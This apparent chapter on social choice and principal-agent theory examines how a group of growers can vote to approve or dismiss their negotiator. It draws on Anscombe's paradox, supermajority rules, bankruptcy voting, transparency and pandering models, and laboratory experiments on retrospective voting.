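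The choice of measure matters more than Ferejohn's result suggests. If the growers judge by the total they receive, they can catch the negotiator who kept 35, because only 55 of the 90 reached them. But a negotiator who keeps nothing and pays five growers 18 each and the other four nothing would pass, because the full 90 reached the group. Judging by the total protects the group from its agent but does not protect a minority from the majority. To protect the four, the growers would have to judge by something like the smallest payment any of them received.

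### Anscombe's paradox

Members can also fall out over an agent when there is no money to divide. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described how a majority can be frustrated by an agent who does what the majority wants on every issue. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues, which fits a group of five growers:

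| Grower | Weekly deliveries? | Machine grading? | Payment in instalments? | Wishes met by yes to all | Wishes met by no to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Second | No | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| Third | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |

Each proposal has a majority of three to two, so a negotiator who follows the majority agrees to all three. If growers approve of her only if they got their way on most proposals, the first three vote against her and she fails. A negotiator who refused all three proposals, against the majority's wishes, would pass by three votes to two.

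The contract that the growers reject meets nine of their fifteen wishes, while the one they approve meets only six. The fourth and fifth growers got everything they wanted from the rejected contract, but their yes votes count no more than those of mildly satisfied growers would. If the growers voted on each of the three issues separately, the negotiator who followed the majority would win approval, but the first three growers would be no happier with the contract as a whole.

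The negotiator can usually avoid the problem by going against the majority on a few issues. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, prove that some package always gets at least as much support as opposition while following the majority on more than half the issues. Here, if she agreed to weekly deliveries and machine grading but refused instalments, she would pass by four votes to one, with only the third grower against. Refusing either of the other proposals instead would work equally well but disappoint a different grower, so an agent who knows everyone's views can choose who loses.

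This guarantee depends on the growers agreeing on how important each issue is. Baharav and colleagues show that if the group has even two different sets of priorities, the packages that pass a vote can be arbitrarily far from what the majority wants on each issue. A negotiator who needs the group's approval may then have to go against the majority on most issues.

Wagner (1983) showed in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three quarters of the members. This is because, when an agent follows every majority, the average majority equals the average share of issues on which members get their way. She loses the final vote only if fewer than half the members got their way on most issues. Even if those members got their way on every issue and the rest on half, the average would be below three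 quarters. In the example, it is 60 percent. A group could check its average majority before reading much into a rejection.

### Passing on every count and failing overall

The growers who accepted the price and the delivery terms separately but rejected them together were in a discursive dilemma. It is easier to see how members can exploit such a dilemma in a smaller group. Suppose three growers review the negotiator and agree that she served the group only if she both stayed within her mandate and took the best offer.

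| Member | Stayed within mandate? | Took the best offer? | Served the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

The negotiator passes if the group votes on each criterion and draws the conclusion from the results, but fails if it votes directly on the conclusion. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) shows that votes on the criteria can even support a conclusion that every member rejects. In its example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, which they should do only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice. Similarly, a review with three criteria could clear a negotiator whom every member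 thinks unfaithful.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who had earlier identified this problem in courts with several judges, draw a distinction in *The Many as One* that offers some help in choosing between the two methods. They distinguish preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgements, which appeal to some outside standard. Three friends choosing a restaurant don't need to ask whether the two who prefer the bistro agree about why. Similarly, a ballot on whether the growers are content with their negotiator can simply count the answers. But whether she exceeded her mandate is a judgement, and a group that dismisses her for it should be able to say which instruction she broke. In the example it can't, because there is no instruction that most members think she broke.

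Counting votes on the criteria gives members a reason to misreport their views. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a tenure committee with the same pattern of opinions, whose members know how the others will vote. In the growers' version, B believes that the negotiator stayed within her mandate but wants her to fail because she missed the best offer. He can get that result by also voting no on the mandate criterion, which then fails by two to one. C can do the same on the best-offer criterion. If both do so, the minutes will record that she exceeded her mandate and missed the best offer, though on each point two of the three members believe the opposite.

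Members who care more about the criteria than the verdict are tempted to misreport their view of the verdict instead. If the group votes on the verdict and adjusts its findings to fit, B and C may protect their favourable findings by saying that she served the group. Moen concludes that the members' priorities decide the result whichever method the group adopts, and argues from general theorems about voting that no procedure can always make honesty the best strategy. A vote on separate criteria can still show where members disagree, but they are more likely to answer honestly if their answers don't determine what happens to the agent.

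### Unanimity and supermajorities

One remedy for exploitation by a majority is to give every member a veto. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed this for public spending in an 1896 essay, published in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). As *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains, he argued that if everyone had to agree to each public service and the taxes that paid for it, everyone would receive benefits in proportion to what they paid. Under this rule, the four growers would block the negotiator who paid them nothing. She also could not buy all nine votes at 11 each, because that would cost 99 and the harvest brought in only 90.

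The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why any group would accept less than unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they consider a person choosing a voting rule before he knows which side of future votes he will be on. As the number of votes required rises, he expects less harm from others' decisions, and none at unanimity. But he also expects agreement to take more time and effort, especially near unanimity. He should choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the two.

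The next table applies this to the growers, again in thousands of dollars. It assumes the negotiator buys exactly the votes she needs at 11 each, and that under unanimity she must pay everyone 10. The bargaining costs are invented.

| Yes votes needed | Growers paid nothing | Negotiator keeps | Average loss per grower | Bargaining cost per grower | Total per grower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 35 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
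| 6 | 3 | 24 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 2 | 13 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

On these figures, the growers should require eight votes. But the figures are averages, and under that rule one grower can still lose his whole share. A grower who suspects he will be the one left out, perhaps because he has quarrelled with the negotiator, has good reason to insist on nine.

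Bargaining costs rise so steeply because under unanimity any member can block the contract. If voting it down means that the fruit rots, one grower can refuse to approve it unless he gets 50 of the 90. The other eight would then have 5 each, which is better than nothing. A faithful negotiator who insists on equal shares may fail the vote just because one grower is holding out for more. Unanimity keeps a majority from taking more than its share, but it lets a single grower do so. It can also cause errors among members who share every interest, as in the model of strategic juries.

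Dropping the requirement slightly below unanimity removes much of this power. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80 percent of owners to consent is much easier than getting all of them to, because a stubborn owner knows he may not find enough others to join him and so has reason to accept a reasonable offer. Reformers have proposed a similar threshold, 75 percent, for settlements that lawyers negotiate on behalf of many clients.

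Buchanan and Tullock also expect agreement to be harder to reach in large groups and in groups whose members differ sharply. But those differences make members more afraid of what a majority might do to them, so divided groups have the most reason to want near-unanimity even though they find it hardest to reach. They advise such groups to decide fewer things collectively. For the growers, that might mean sharing a negotiator for the price and letting each grower arrange his own deliveries.

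A supermajority rule can also prevent the discursive dilemma. Moen explains that a group voting on k connected propositions cannot contradict itself if it accepts or rejects each one only by a majority larger than (k − 1)/k. With two criteria and a conclusion, k is 3, so the majority must exceed two thirds. Under this rule, however, the group often reaches no verdict. The nine growers who split six to three on price, on terms and on the two together would need seven votes, so they could neither approve nor reject the negotiator on any point.

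### Separate votes and guaranteed minimums

Instead of raising the overall threshold, a group can require a majority within each of its subgroups. Suppose five of the nine growers have large fruit and four have small, and the negotiator must win a majority of both. She now needs three votes from each subgroup, so she can pay six growers 11 each and keep 24, the same as if the rule required six votes out of nine. The separate vote therefore gives the minority no more than an ordinary supermajority would.

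Voting by group works much better if the negotiator must treat members of the same group alike. To win over the small-fruit growers she then has to satisfy all four, and she can't pay both groups more than a faithful negotiator would without spending more than 90. But two small-fruit growers can now block a contract that the other seven want. Somebody also has to draw the groups. If the negotiator draws them, she could form one group from the three growers she means to cheat and four she favours, who would outvote them, and a second group from the other two she favours. The equal-treatment rule prevents this, because the scheme requires paying members of the same group different amounts.

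A guaranteed minimum protects dissenters directly. If a juice factory would have paid each grower 4 for his fruit, the group could require the negotiator's contract to pay everyone at least 4. She would then pay 55 to her five supporters and 16 to the rest, and keep 19 instead of 35. With a minimum of 9, the scheme would be impossible because she would have to pay out 91 from a total of 90. A minimum based on what members could get elsewhere is fairly easy to justify, but it gives dissenters no share of what the group gained by selling together.

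### How creditors vote on a bankruptcy plan

United States bankruptcy law combines most of these remedies. Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company that cannot pay its debts can propose a plan to pay part of them and carry on, and its creditors vote on the plan. The main rules work as follows:

- Before anyone asks creditors for their votes, they must receive a disclosure statement that the court has found adequate.
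- The plan sorts creditors into classes. Claims in the same class must be substantially similar, and the plan must treat them alike unless a creditor agrees to less.
- A class accepts the plan if the creditors who vote yes hold at least two thirds of the money owed to those voting and make up more than half of them by number. The court can disregard votes cast in bad faith.
- Every creditor who votes no must still receive at least what he would get if the company closed and sold everything it owned.
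- If a class rejects the plan, the court can impose it only if at least one class that is taking a loss has accepted, without counting the votes of company insiders. The plan must also not discriminate unfairly against the class that rejected it, and in general nobody who ranks below that class may receive anything until it has been paid in full.

In one example, the growers' buyer collapses owing one grower 50 and eight others 5 each, for a total of 90. The plan offers 60 cents on the dollar, while closing the company would yield 40 cents. If the eight small creditors vote yes and the large one votes no, the plan has eight of nine votes but only 44 percent of the debt, so it fails. If the large creditor and three small ones vote yes, it has 72 percent of the debt but only four votes, so it also fails. It passes if one more small creditor votes yes. The four who voted no are bound by the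 result, but they receive the same 60 cents as everyone else.

The unfaithful negotiator would do badly under these rules. If all nine growers had equal claims and belonged to one class, her plan to pay some 11 and others nothing would break the rule of equal treatment before anyone voted. If she put the four in a class of their own, the law would treat that class as having rejected the plan because it receives nothing. She would then have to persuade a judge that the four would have got nothing anyway, and that she could keep 35 while they went unpaid.

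These protections rely on facts that the approval test was supposed to make unnecessary. Creditors have claims of a definite size, which the court uses to decide whom to group together and what counts as equal treatment. The growers would have to agree on their fair shares before they could use the same rules. The minimum also depends on an estimate of what the company would fetch if it closed, which the two sides may dispute. If the judge accepts 20 cents on the dollar when the true figure is 40, a plan that pays dissenters 25 will satisfy the rule but leave them worse off than if the company had shut down.

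## Theory: how agents behave when they know they will be inspected

The negotiator knows from the start that the growers will read her file and vote on it, so she can choose her actions and her paperwork with the vote in mind. So far we have treated her as though she expected nobody to look. Knowing about the vote may make her more faithful, but it may also make an honest and capable negotiator worse at her job.

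### Why watching usually helps

The economist Bengt Holmström made the classic argument for watching an agent in 1979. He considered one principal who hires one agent but can't see the agent's effort. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) summarises Holmström's finding as showing that more information about the agent never hurts the principal and, under mild assumptions, strictly helps. Any signal that reveals more about effort than the agent's results already do makes a better contract possible.

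Suppose the negotiator would canvass every buyer for $2,000, and canvassing raises the chance of a good price from 40 to 80 percent. If the growers see only the price, they must promise her a $5,000 bonus for a good one, because canvassing raises her chance of getting the bonus by only 40 percentage points. The bonus costs them $4,000 on average. If a reliable call log shows whether she canvassed, they can pay her $2,000 for canvassing instead.

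This argument depends on a contract that fixes in advance what the agent receives for each thing the principal might observe. Under the approval test, the growers decide how to interpret the evidence only after seeing it. The negotiator therefore works to build her reputation, a motive economists call career concerns. More information can then hurt the growers because, as Holmström later noted, an agent has less reason to work hard to prove her ability when people already know it well.

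### Punishing the past and choosing for the future

A vote on past conduct often decides who gets the job next. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts using a vote to sanction past conduct with using it to select a good candidate. The two uses interfere with each other when candidates differ, which they do not in Ferejohn's threshold model.

Suppose the growers announce that they will dismiss any negotiator who neglects the canvass. Their current negotiator neglects it, but her file shows that she is unusually good at reading buyers. They expect her to bring in $85,000 next year, against $80,000 from anyone else. Dismissing her would cost them $5,000, so growers who look only to the future will keep her, and if she foresees this she has no reason to canvass. By the same reasoning, they will dismiss a diligent negotiator if they learn that she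 would bring in only $75,000, however hard she worked.

The growers' threat to dismiss a negotiator for neglect is believable only if they sometimes carry it out, even when she is the best one available. If they want to keep her, they must sometimes forgive her, which weakens the threat. They could avoid some of this conflict by using her fee to punish past neglect and the ballot only to decide whether to keep her.

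The conflict mostly disappears if negotiators differ mainly in whether they are willing to cheat, because evidence of cheating is then a reason both to punish and to replace. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a similar case, in which good politicians always make an effort and opportunists may shirk. They find that voters can always get good results in the long run, but not always by the same means. Where conditions favour incentives, effort lasts in some equilibria and some shirking persists in others. Where they do not, voters never fully discipline the opportunists and get good results mainly by selecting good politicians.

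### An expert who ignores what she knows

Prat's model leaves out laziness and theft. His agent is an expert who only wants people to think her able, and the model works as follows:

1. The agent is either able or ordinary. Nobody knows which, including her.
2. One of two choices is right, depending on the state of the world.
3. She receives a private signal about which it is. The signal is more accurate if she is able.
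4. She makes her choice.
5. The principal sees whether it was right, and may or may not see what she chose. He then revises his belief that she is able.

Prat's numerical example can be applied to the growers. The negotiator must sell to either an old packing house or a new exporter, and in any year each is equally likely to be the better buyer. Half of all negotiators are able. An able negotiator always recognises a year when the exporter is better, but has to guess when the packing house is better. An ordinary one guesses every year. A negotiator's signal is her hunch about which buyer to choose.

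A hunch in favour of the exporter is evidence that she is able, because able negotiators have it 75 percent of the time and ordinary ones 50 percent. A grower who knew she had this hunch would raise his estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 to 60 percent. A hunch for the packing house would lower it to 33 percent. Prat calls the signal that suggests higher ability the smart one.

Now suppose the growers see both her choice and how it turned out, and they believe that she follows her hunches. They will judge her like this:

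| Her choice | The better buyer | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Exporter | 67% |
| Exporter | Packing house | 50% |
| Packing house | Exporter | 0% |
| Packing house | Packing house | 50% |

Choosing the exporter never makes the negotiator look worse, and it makes her look much better in years when the exporter is the better buyer. Suppose her hunch favours the packing house, which is then twice as likely as the exporter to be the better buyer. If she follows the hunch, the growers will on average think it 33 percent likely that she is able. If she picks the exporter, the average is 56 percent, so she picks the exporter despite her hunch.

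The growers can work this out, so they stop believing that she follows her hunches. In equilibrium, she makes the same choice every year regardless of what she knows. Because the growers can see her choices, she now finds the better buyer only half the time, and they can no longer learn anything about her ability, since able and ordinary negotiators behave identically.

Suppose instead that an accountant tells the growers only whether the negotiator found the better buyer, not which one she chose. The growers now put the chance that she is able at 60 percent if she succeeded and 33 percent if she failed. (Prat prints 40 percent for failure, but his own assumptions give one third.) The negotiator with a packing-house hunch can expect them to put that chance at 51 percent on average if she follows the hunch and 42 percent if she doesn't, so she follows it. Negotiators find the better buyer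 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50, and the growers learn something about who is able.

The trouble arises when ability matters much more in one kind of year than in the other. Call the smart signal's state the showy state and the other the plain state. Let A be the difference between an able and an ordinary agent's chance of recognising the showy state, and let B be the same difference for the plain state. If p is the probability of the showy state, an agent whose choices are visible can follow her signals in equilibrium only if:

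B / A ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × [chance of the smart signal in the plain state / chance of the smart signal in the showy state]

Both chances in the second bracket are averages over able and ordinary agents. In the example, B is zero because nobody recognises a packing-house year, while the right-hand side is two thirds, so the condition fails. It would hold if able negotiators could also recognise packing-house years at least 75 percent of the time. The growers could then safely read the whole file, because the negotiator would make the same choices as if they saw only results, and the growers could judge her ability better.

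Even then, it matters whether the growers vote before the results are in. If able negotiators recognise 90 percent of packing-house years, a negotiator who has a packing-house hunch can expect an average of 47 percent by following it. If the growers will know the results when they vote, picking the exporter gives her only 30 percent, so the risk of being seen to fail keeps her following the hunch. If they will know her choice but not the results, picking the exporter gives her 52 percent, and she abandons the hunch. Transparency of consequence therefore makes transparency of action safer, and Prat proves that the more likely a principal is to observe results, the more of the agent's actions he can safely observe.

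A group that would do better not to look at its agent's choice will find it hard to keep from looking. Once the negotiator has followed her hunch and signed, the growers can only gain from finding out which buyer she chose. Prat shows that the temptation to look tends to be strongest when a promise not to look is most valuable, because very unequal signals reveal the most about ability. A resolution to keep the choice secret won't help if five growers can repeal it the following week.

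How much this should worry a group depends on what it fears from its agent. Prat's expert never wants to cheat, so the principal loses no protection by hiding the expert's choices. But if a negotiator might keep part of the growers' proceeds, hiding the negotiator's conduct is risky, because growers who saw only their own cheques could miss the theft. Prat also assumes that the agent knows nothing about her own ability. He reports that if she does know something about it, the pull towards conformity is weaker, but his main results still hold.

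### Giving members what they already believe

An agent can also act to match what the members already think is right. Prat describes an earlier model by Canice Prendergast in which a worker who has an idea of what his boss believes slants his report towards that belief. Political scientists call this behaviour pandering when officials do it.

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) model an official who serves one term and then faces a vote. In each term, she chooses between two actions. She knows which is better for the voters, but they only have an opinion. She may or may not share their interests. She wants to take the action she prefers and to stay in office.

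For the growers, the actions might be selling early and selling late. Suppose they think early sale is right with probability 0.6, and 80 percent of negotiators share their interests. The rest always prefer whichever date is worse for the growers. Over two seasons, with no news about whether the first decision was right before the vote, Maskin and Tirole's formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Right decisions expected, out of two |
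|---|---|
| Growers choose the date themselves | 1.20 |
| Negotiator serves both seasons without a vote | 1.60 |
| Vote after one season, negotiator cares most about keeping the job | 1.40 |
| Vote after one season, negotiator cares most about the decision | 1.63 |

In the third row, every negotiator sells early, whatever she knows, and passes the vote. The growers therefore learn nothing about their negotiator from the vote, and they would have done better to hire her for two seasons without one.

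In the last row, negotiators act on their own preferences, and the growers keep only those who sold early. This is sensible because faithful negotiators sell early 60 percent of the time and unfaithful ones 40 percent. But the growers also reject the 40 percent of faithful negotiators who correctly sold late. The gain over having no vote is tiny.

Pandering also changes what an agent tries to find out. Maskin and Tirole show that if learning the right answer takes money or effort, an official who faces a vote is less likely to learn it than one who doesn't. She may spend the money on opinion polls instead. A negotiator who needs the growers' approval has reason to call the growers before she calls the buyers.

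Here too, the remedy is for the growers to learn whether the decision was right before they vote. If that is likely enough, even a negotiator desperate to keep the job will choose correctly. An earlier model, published in 2001 by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, also allows for voters to learn the result before the vote, but its official wants to prove her competence rather than her loyalty. She has a reason to pander when the race is close and voters are unlikely to learn the result in time. If she is far ahead of her rival or far behind, one decision won't change the vote, so she may as well follow her own information. Similarly, a negotiator whom everybody already trusts can agree to an unpopular contract without losing the vote.

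In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), the political scientists Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita use models like these to argue that better-informed or more rational voters sometimes get better government and sometimes worse, because politicians adjust to the way people vote. Extra information hurts in the exporter example. Extra rationality can hurt when a negotiator has neglected the canvass but is still the best available. Rational growers forgive her, so she neglects it again. Growers who would dismiss her out of annoyance, even though they would be worse off without her, may never have to, because she knows they would and does the canvass. So a group can't judge a reform of the vote only by whether it helps members judge a fixed set of files.

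### Bargaining in front of the members

If the members can read a negotiator's file, the opponent may get to read it too. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $90,000 for the harvest, and the growers' only alternative is to sell to a juice factory for $36,000. If the buyer learns that the growers have no better alternative, he can offer $40,000 and wait. Prat calls this risk the third-party rationale for secrecy, and gives the examples of voters who forgo information that would help a hostile country and shareholders who keep secrets from competitors.

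Openness can distort bargaining even when no confidential information leaks. In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare public and private negotiations. Public bargaining helps constituents hold their representatives to account, but it can also encourage representatives to posture by taking a hard line to prove their loyalty, at the risk of losing the deal.

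Suppose the growers suspect that their negotiator is secretly working for the buyer. She could settle at $90,000 straight away. If she demands $100,000, there is an even chance that the buyer will agree and an even chance that he will walk away, leaving the growers to sell to the juice factory. The demand is worth $68,000 on average, $22,000 less than settling. A loyal negotiator would gain nothing by making it in private, but she may make it to look loyal when the growers are watching, because someone in the buyer's pay would be unlikely to do so.

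Unskilled negotiators have a similar motive. In a model by John Fingleton and Michael Raith, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a skilled agent can tell what the other side will accept. An unskilled agent bargains more aggressively when the people she represents can watch the whole process than when they see only the final deal, because she wants them to think she has judged her opponent well. Growers who read the transcript may therefore mistake toughness for a good understanding of the buyer.

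Negotiators can also avoid inspection by moving the important bargaining out of view. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines three decades of talks in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. The paper argues that as formal meetings open to the public, negotiators have an incentive to move sensitive discussions into informal breaks. If so, a rule that opens every meeting may give the members a complete transcript of the meetings but still leave out the more important part of the negotiation.

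Private talks can also harm those left out of them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private talks to settle disputes at the World Trade Organization let governments strike deals at the expense of countries outside the room. The growers' negotiator could likewise agree to a grading rule that suits the buyer and five growers but ruins the other four. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that experimental subjects who had to compete for favours from those in power did so through private channels. When the experimenters made all communication public, subjects competed less and the outcomes were more equal. Growers might similarly undercut one another to get into the negotiator's majority. The case for privacy is therefore stronger when members share an interest against an outsider than when they are dividing the proceeds among themselves.

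### Three ways to limit the damage

The simplest compromise is to delay disclosure. The growers could open the file only after the negotiator has signed. Prat reports that more than thirty countries have open-government codes and that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. The convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 met in secret, which the delegate George Mason called "a proper precaution" against people misjudging unfinished work. Prat also describes proposals for investment funds to disclose their trades after a delay, usually sixty days, to stop others from copying the trades or buying ahead of the fund.

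Delaying disclosure protects against leaks, but it does not by itself stop an agent from choosing what will look good to the members. If the negotiator knows that the growers will eventually read the file and then vote, choosing the packing house will look as bad in March as it would have in October. Waiting helps only if the results are known by then, and in Prat's original example the agent ignores her hunch even when they will be. Waiting also means the growers lose the chance to stop a bad contract before it binds them. If they sell to the same buyer every year, he may still learn from the old file how their negotiator works.

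Alternatively, two trusted growers could read everything as it happens and keep it to themselves. Two people are less likely to leak than nine, and they could stop a crooked deal in time. But the other growers couldn't correct the inspectors' mistakes, and a negotiator who wanted to charm or bribe her judges would have only two to win over. The group must also find inspectors whose interests match everyone else's, which is difficult if large-fruit and small-fruit growers want different contracts.

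Using expert inspectors does not solve the problem of conformity either. Prat points to a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which suggested that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. This is surprising, because professionals with large stakes usually monitor pension funds, while mutual funds have many small investors who presumably pay less attention. One explanation the three considered is that the close monitoring did harm. Pension sponsors choose managers after hearing them explain their strategies, whereas mutual fund investors mostly go by returns. In a 2004 draft of his paper, Prat gives the example of a manager who buys high-tech shares against her own judgement because investors expect an able manager to recognise a good time to buy them. The returns are consistent with Prat's theory but do not prove it, since the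 two kinds of fund differ in other ways. Still, a group that appoints inspectors could ask them to look for bribes and concealed offers, and judge ability by results instead.

The last option is to disclose the agent's reasons and results together before the vote. A negotiator with a hunch that the packing house is the better choice could put her evidence in the file, perhaps a list of suppliers whom the exporter had failed to pay. If the growers can check the evidence, they can see that her hunch was sound, and she has less need to pretend she favors the exporter. Reasons that nobody can check are much less useful, because a negotiator who picks the exporter for show can easily write an enthusiastic memo about exporters.

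Results can take a long time to appear. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions everyone can read immediately but whose effects take years. A group that waits that long leaves a bad agent in place or pays a good one late, and may find by then that luck affected the outcome as much as the agent did. Asking an agent for written reasons also affects what she writes. In its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, the United States Supreme Court observed that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". A negotiator who has doubts about the exporter may decide to keep them out of the file, and the growers would then read a tidier version of her reasoning.

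## Laboratory experiments on how people judge an agent

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter knows how good an agent is before anyone judges it, so she can count the mistakes people make. Growers who approve a negotiator can't count theirs, because they may never find out whether the negotiator was faithful. The experiments below test how people judge agents, when people defer to someone better informed, and how agents behave when others can watch them.

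### Keeping or replacing an allocator

Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, reduced the problem to a simple game. An "allocator" pays a participant over many rounds, and the participant then decides whether to keep the allocator or replace it. The participant does best by giving every round equal weight when judging the allocator. The researchers told participants this and gave them a financial incentive to do it.

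Earlier studies of real elections had suggested that voters reward politicians for recent events and for luck, but it was hard to be sure this was a mistake. A voter might reasonably think that a president's last year predicts the next term better than the first year does. In the game, recent results predict future ones no better than earlier results do. The game also has no parties and no long record to read, so people who judge badly in it are unlikely to do better with a real agent.

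Three experiments used the game. In the first, some participants learned well in advance that they would have to make a choice, while others learned only shortly before it. Those who learned late gave more weight to recent rounds and less to the allocator's overall performance. Perhaps people who expect to judge keep a running account, while those who don't must rely on memory. If so, a group should tell its members about the vote when it hires the agent rather than near the end of the term.

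The harm from this error depends on its size. Suppose a good negotiator averages $10 a crate and a bad one $9, and luck shifts the price of each sale by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of $2. A grower looks at sixteen sales and approves the negotiator if the average price seems to be above $9.50.

| How the grower weighs the sixteen sales | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| All equally | 16% |
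| Last four count double | 17% |
| Last four count five times as much | 22% |
| Only the last four count | 31% |

It hardly matters if the growers give recent sales a little too much weight, as long as the negotiator doesn't know about it. But a bad negotiator who knows that they look only at the last four sales can deliver $8.67 a crate on the first twelve and $10 on the last four. She still averages $9, but the growers now approve her 69 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. A grower who weighs all sixteen sales equally approves her only 16 percent of the time, however she arranges them.

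In the second experiment, a lottery unrelated to the allocator changed participants' earnings and also influenced their decisions about the allocator. Growers might similarly blame their negotiator for a bad year with another crop. If an unrelated gain or loss, each equally likely, shifts a grower's impression of the average price by 50 cents, the rate of wrong verdicts in the example rises from 16 to 26 percent. In a large group, the effects of individual luck would partly cancel out, but the effect of a frost that hits everyone would not.

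In the third experiment, participants gave recent performance more weight when rhetoric drew attention to it. The wording of the ballot and the summary of the record could do the same in the approval test. A negotiator who has just signed a good contract would like the growers to think about how they are doing now. She has less control over which years they compare if the question names the whole period and every year's results are printed beside it.

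People can also favour the most recent evidence when they have no stake in the result. In *The Recency Bias in the Attribution of Credit and Blame*, Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024) had the members of three-person teams work one after another on a timed building task. Reviewers who had taken no part then evaluated the builders and showed a recency bias in assigning credit and blame. If one negotiator finds the buyer, a second agrees the price and a third signs the contract, the growers may give the third too much of the credit or blame. Appointing outsiders to judge would not necessarily solve this.

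### Punishing the past or picking the best

Participants in the allocator game were choosing who would pay them next, so their task was selection. In *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, Woon (2012) asked whether voters also treat elections as selection when they can use their votes to punish politicians. Voters in his laboratory elections could not directly observe the traits that made one politician better than another. In theory, a forward-looking voter should use past conduct only as a clue to those traits, which weakens the threat of punishment.

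Contrary to the theory's prediction, Woon's voters tended strongly to vote retrospectively, rewarding or punishing what the politician had already done. From further experiments, he concluded that they did this partly as a simple way to cope with a difficult inference, and that they also seemed to want to hold politicians to account.

This is fairly encouraging for the approval test, which asks about past conduct. Growers who vote like Woon's subjects would be inclined to punish a negotiator who neglected the canvass, even if she was still the best available, so she has reason to take their threat seriously. But the allocator experiments suggest that they may also punish her for a frost she couldn't control, so members can judge the past honestly and still often be wrong.

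In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (2014), Woon later tested whether agents pander when voters cannot see the results of the agents' decisions. Voters created the incentives that the theory predicts, though these were weaker than predicted, and the subjects playing politicians did not take advantage of them. The models of pandering may therefore exaggerate how readily agents abandon their own judgement for votes. But a student who holds office for a few minutes has little to lose by ignoring the voters, and a negotiator who depends on the job for income may respond more strongly to the same incentive.

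### Voters who know only what they received

Collier, McKelvey and colleagues (1987), in *Retrospective voting*, tested how well voters with almost no information could control an agent. Subjects played both voters and candidates in repeated two-candidate elections. The winner chose a position on a line, which could stand for a tax rate or a delivery date. Each voter had one ideal position and earned less the further the winner's choice was from it. Nobody knew how positions translated into earnings. Voters saw only what they had received under the present and past incumbents.

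Candidates still moved towards the median voter's ideal, the position with as many voters on one side as on the other. Incumbents who strayed far from it left a majority worse off than they could be, and those voters could replace them. So voters can sometimes influence an agent without reading its file, by voting repeatedly based on their own earnings, at least when a new candidate can easily try something different.

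The median position may still be a poor measure of the group's interests. If five growers want delivery in the first week and four want it in the ninth, the median grower wants the first week. A negotiator who agrees to that week will keep her majority, although four growers get delivery eight weeks earlier than they wanted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that voting makes an agent responsive to a majority, but it does not show that the agent is faithful to everyone.

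In a follow-up, *The Rationally Uninformed Electorate*, Collier, Ordeshook and Williams (1989) let voters buy information about the candidates. Voters bought less and relied more on past experience when the candidates' strategies were stable. During unstable periods, they were more likely to buy if their votes were likely to matter, if the information was reliable, and if their own earnings had changed a lot. This fits Downs's argument about why people stay uninformed and suggests when growers will open the file. They might open it after a sudden drop in income, but they would have no such prompt if their negotiator had taken the same small cut every year.

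### Deferring to an expert who may be corrupt

Some members will understand the record much better than others. In theory, the less informed should sometimes abstain, because their votes may cancel out better ones. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. But the member who understands the record best may also be biased, for example by friendship with the negotiator or by wanting her job.

Morton and Tyran (2014), in *Corruption in Committees*, studied voting in committees of three. One of two options was right, each with equal probability, and each member received a private signal about which. One member, the expert, received a more accurate signal than the other two. The non-experts and an honest expert wanted the committee to choose the right option, but a corrupt expert wanted a particular option to win whether or not it was right. The non-experts knew how likely corruption was,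 but not whether their expert was corrupt or which option she would favour if she were. Each non-expert could vote or abstain, and a coin toss settled ties.

The researchers varied two things. In one treatment the expert's signal was right 90 percent of the time and the others' 65 percent. In another the figures were 83 and 79 percent. The probability that the expert was corrupt was zero, 10 percent or 35 percent. From these figures one can work out how often a committee would reach the right answer if honest members followed their signals whenever they voted:

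| Accuracy of expert and others | Chance of corruption | Both others abstain | All three vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 65% | 0 | 90% | 83% |
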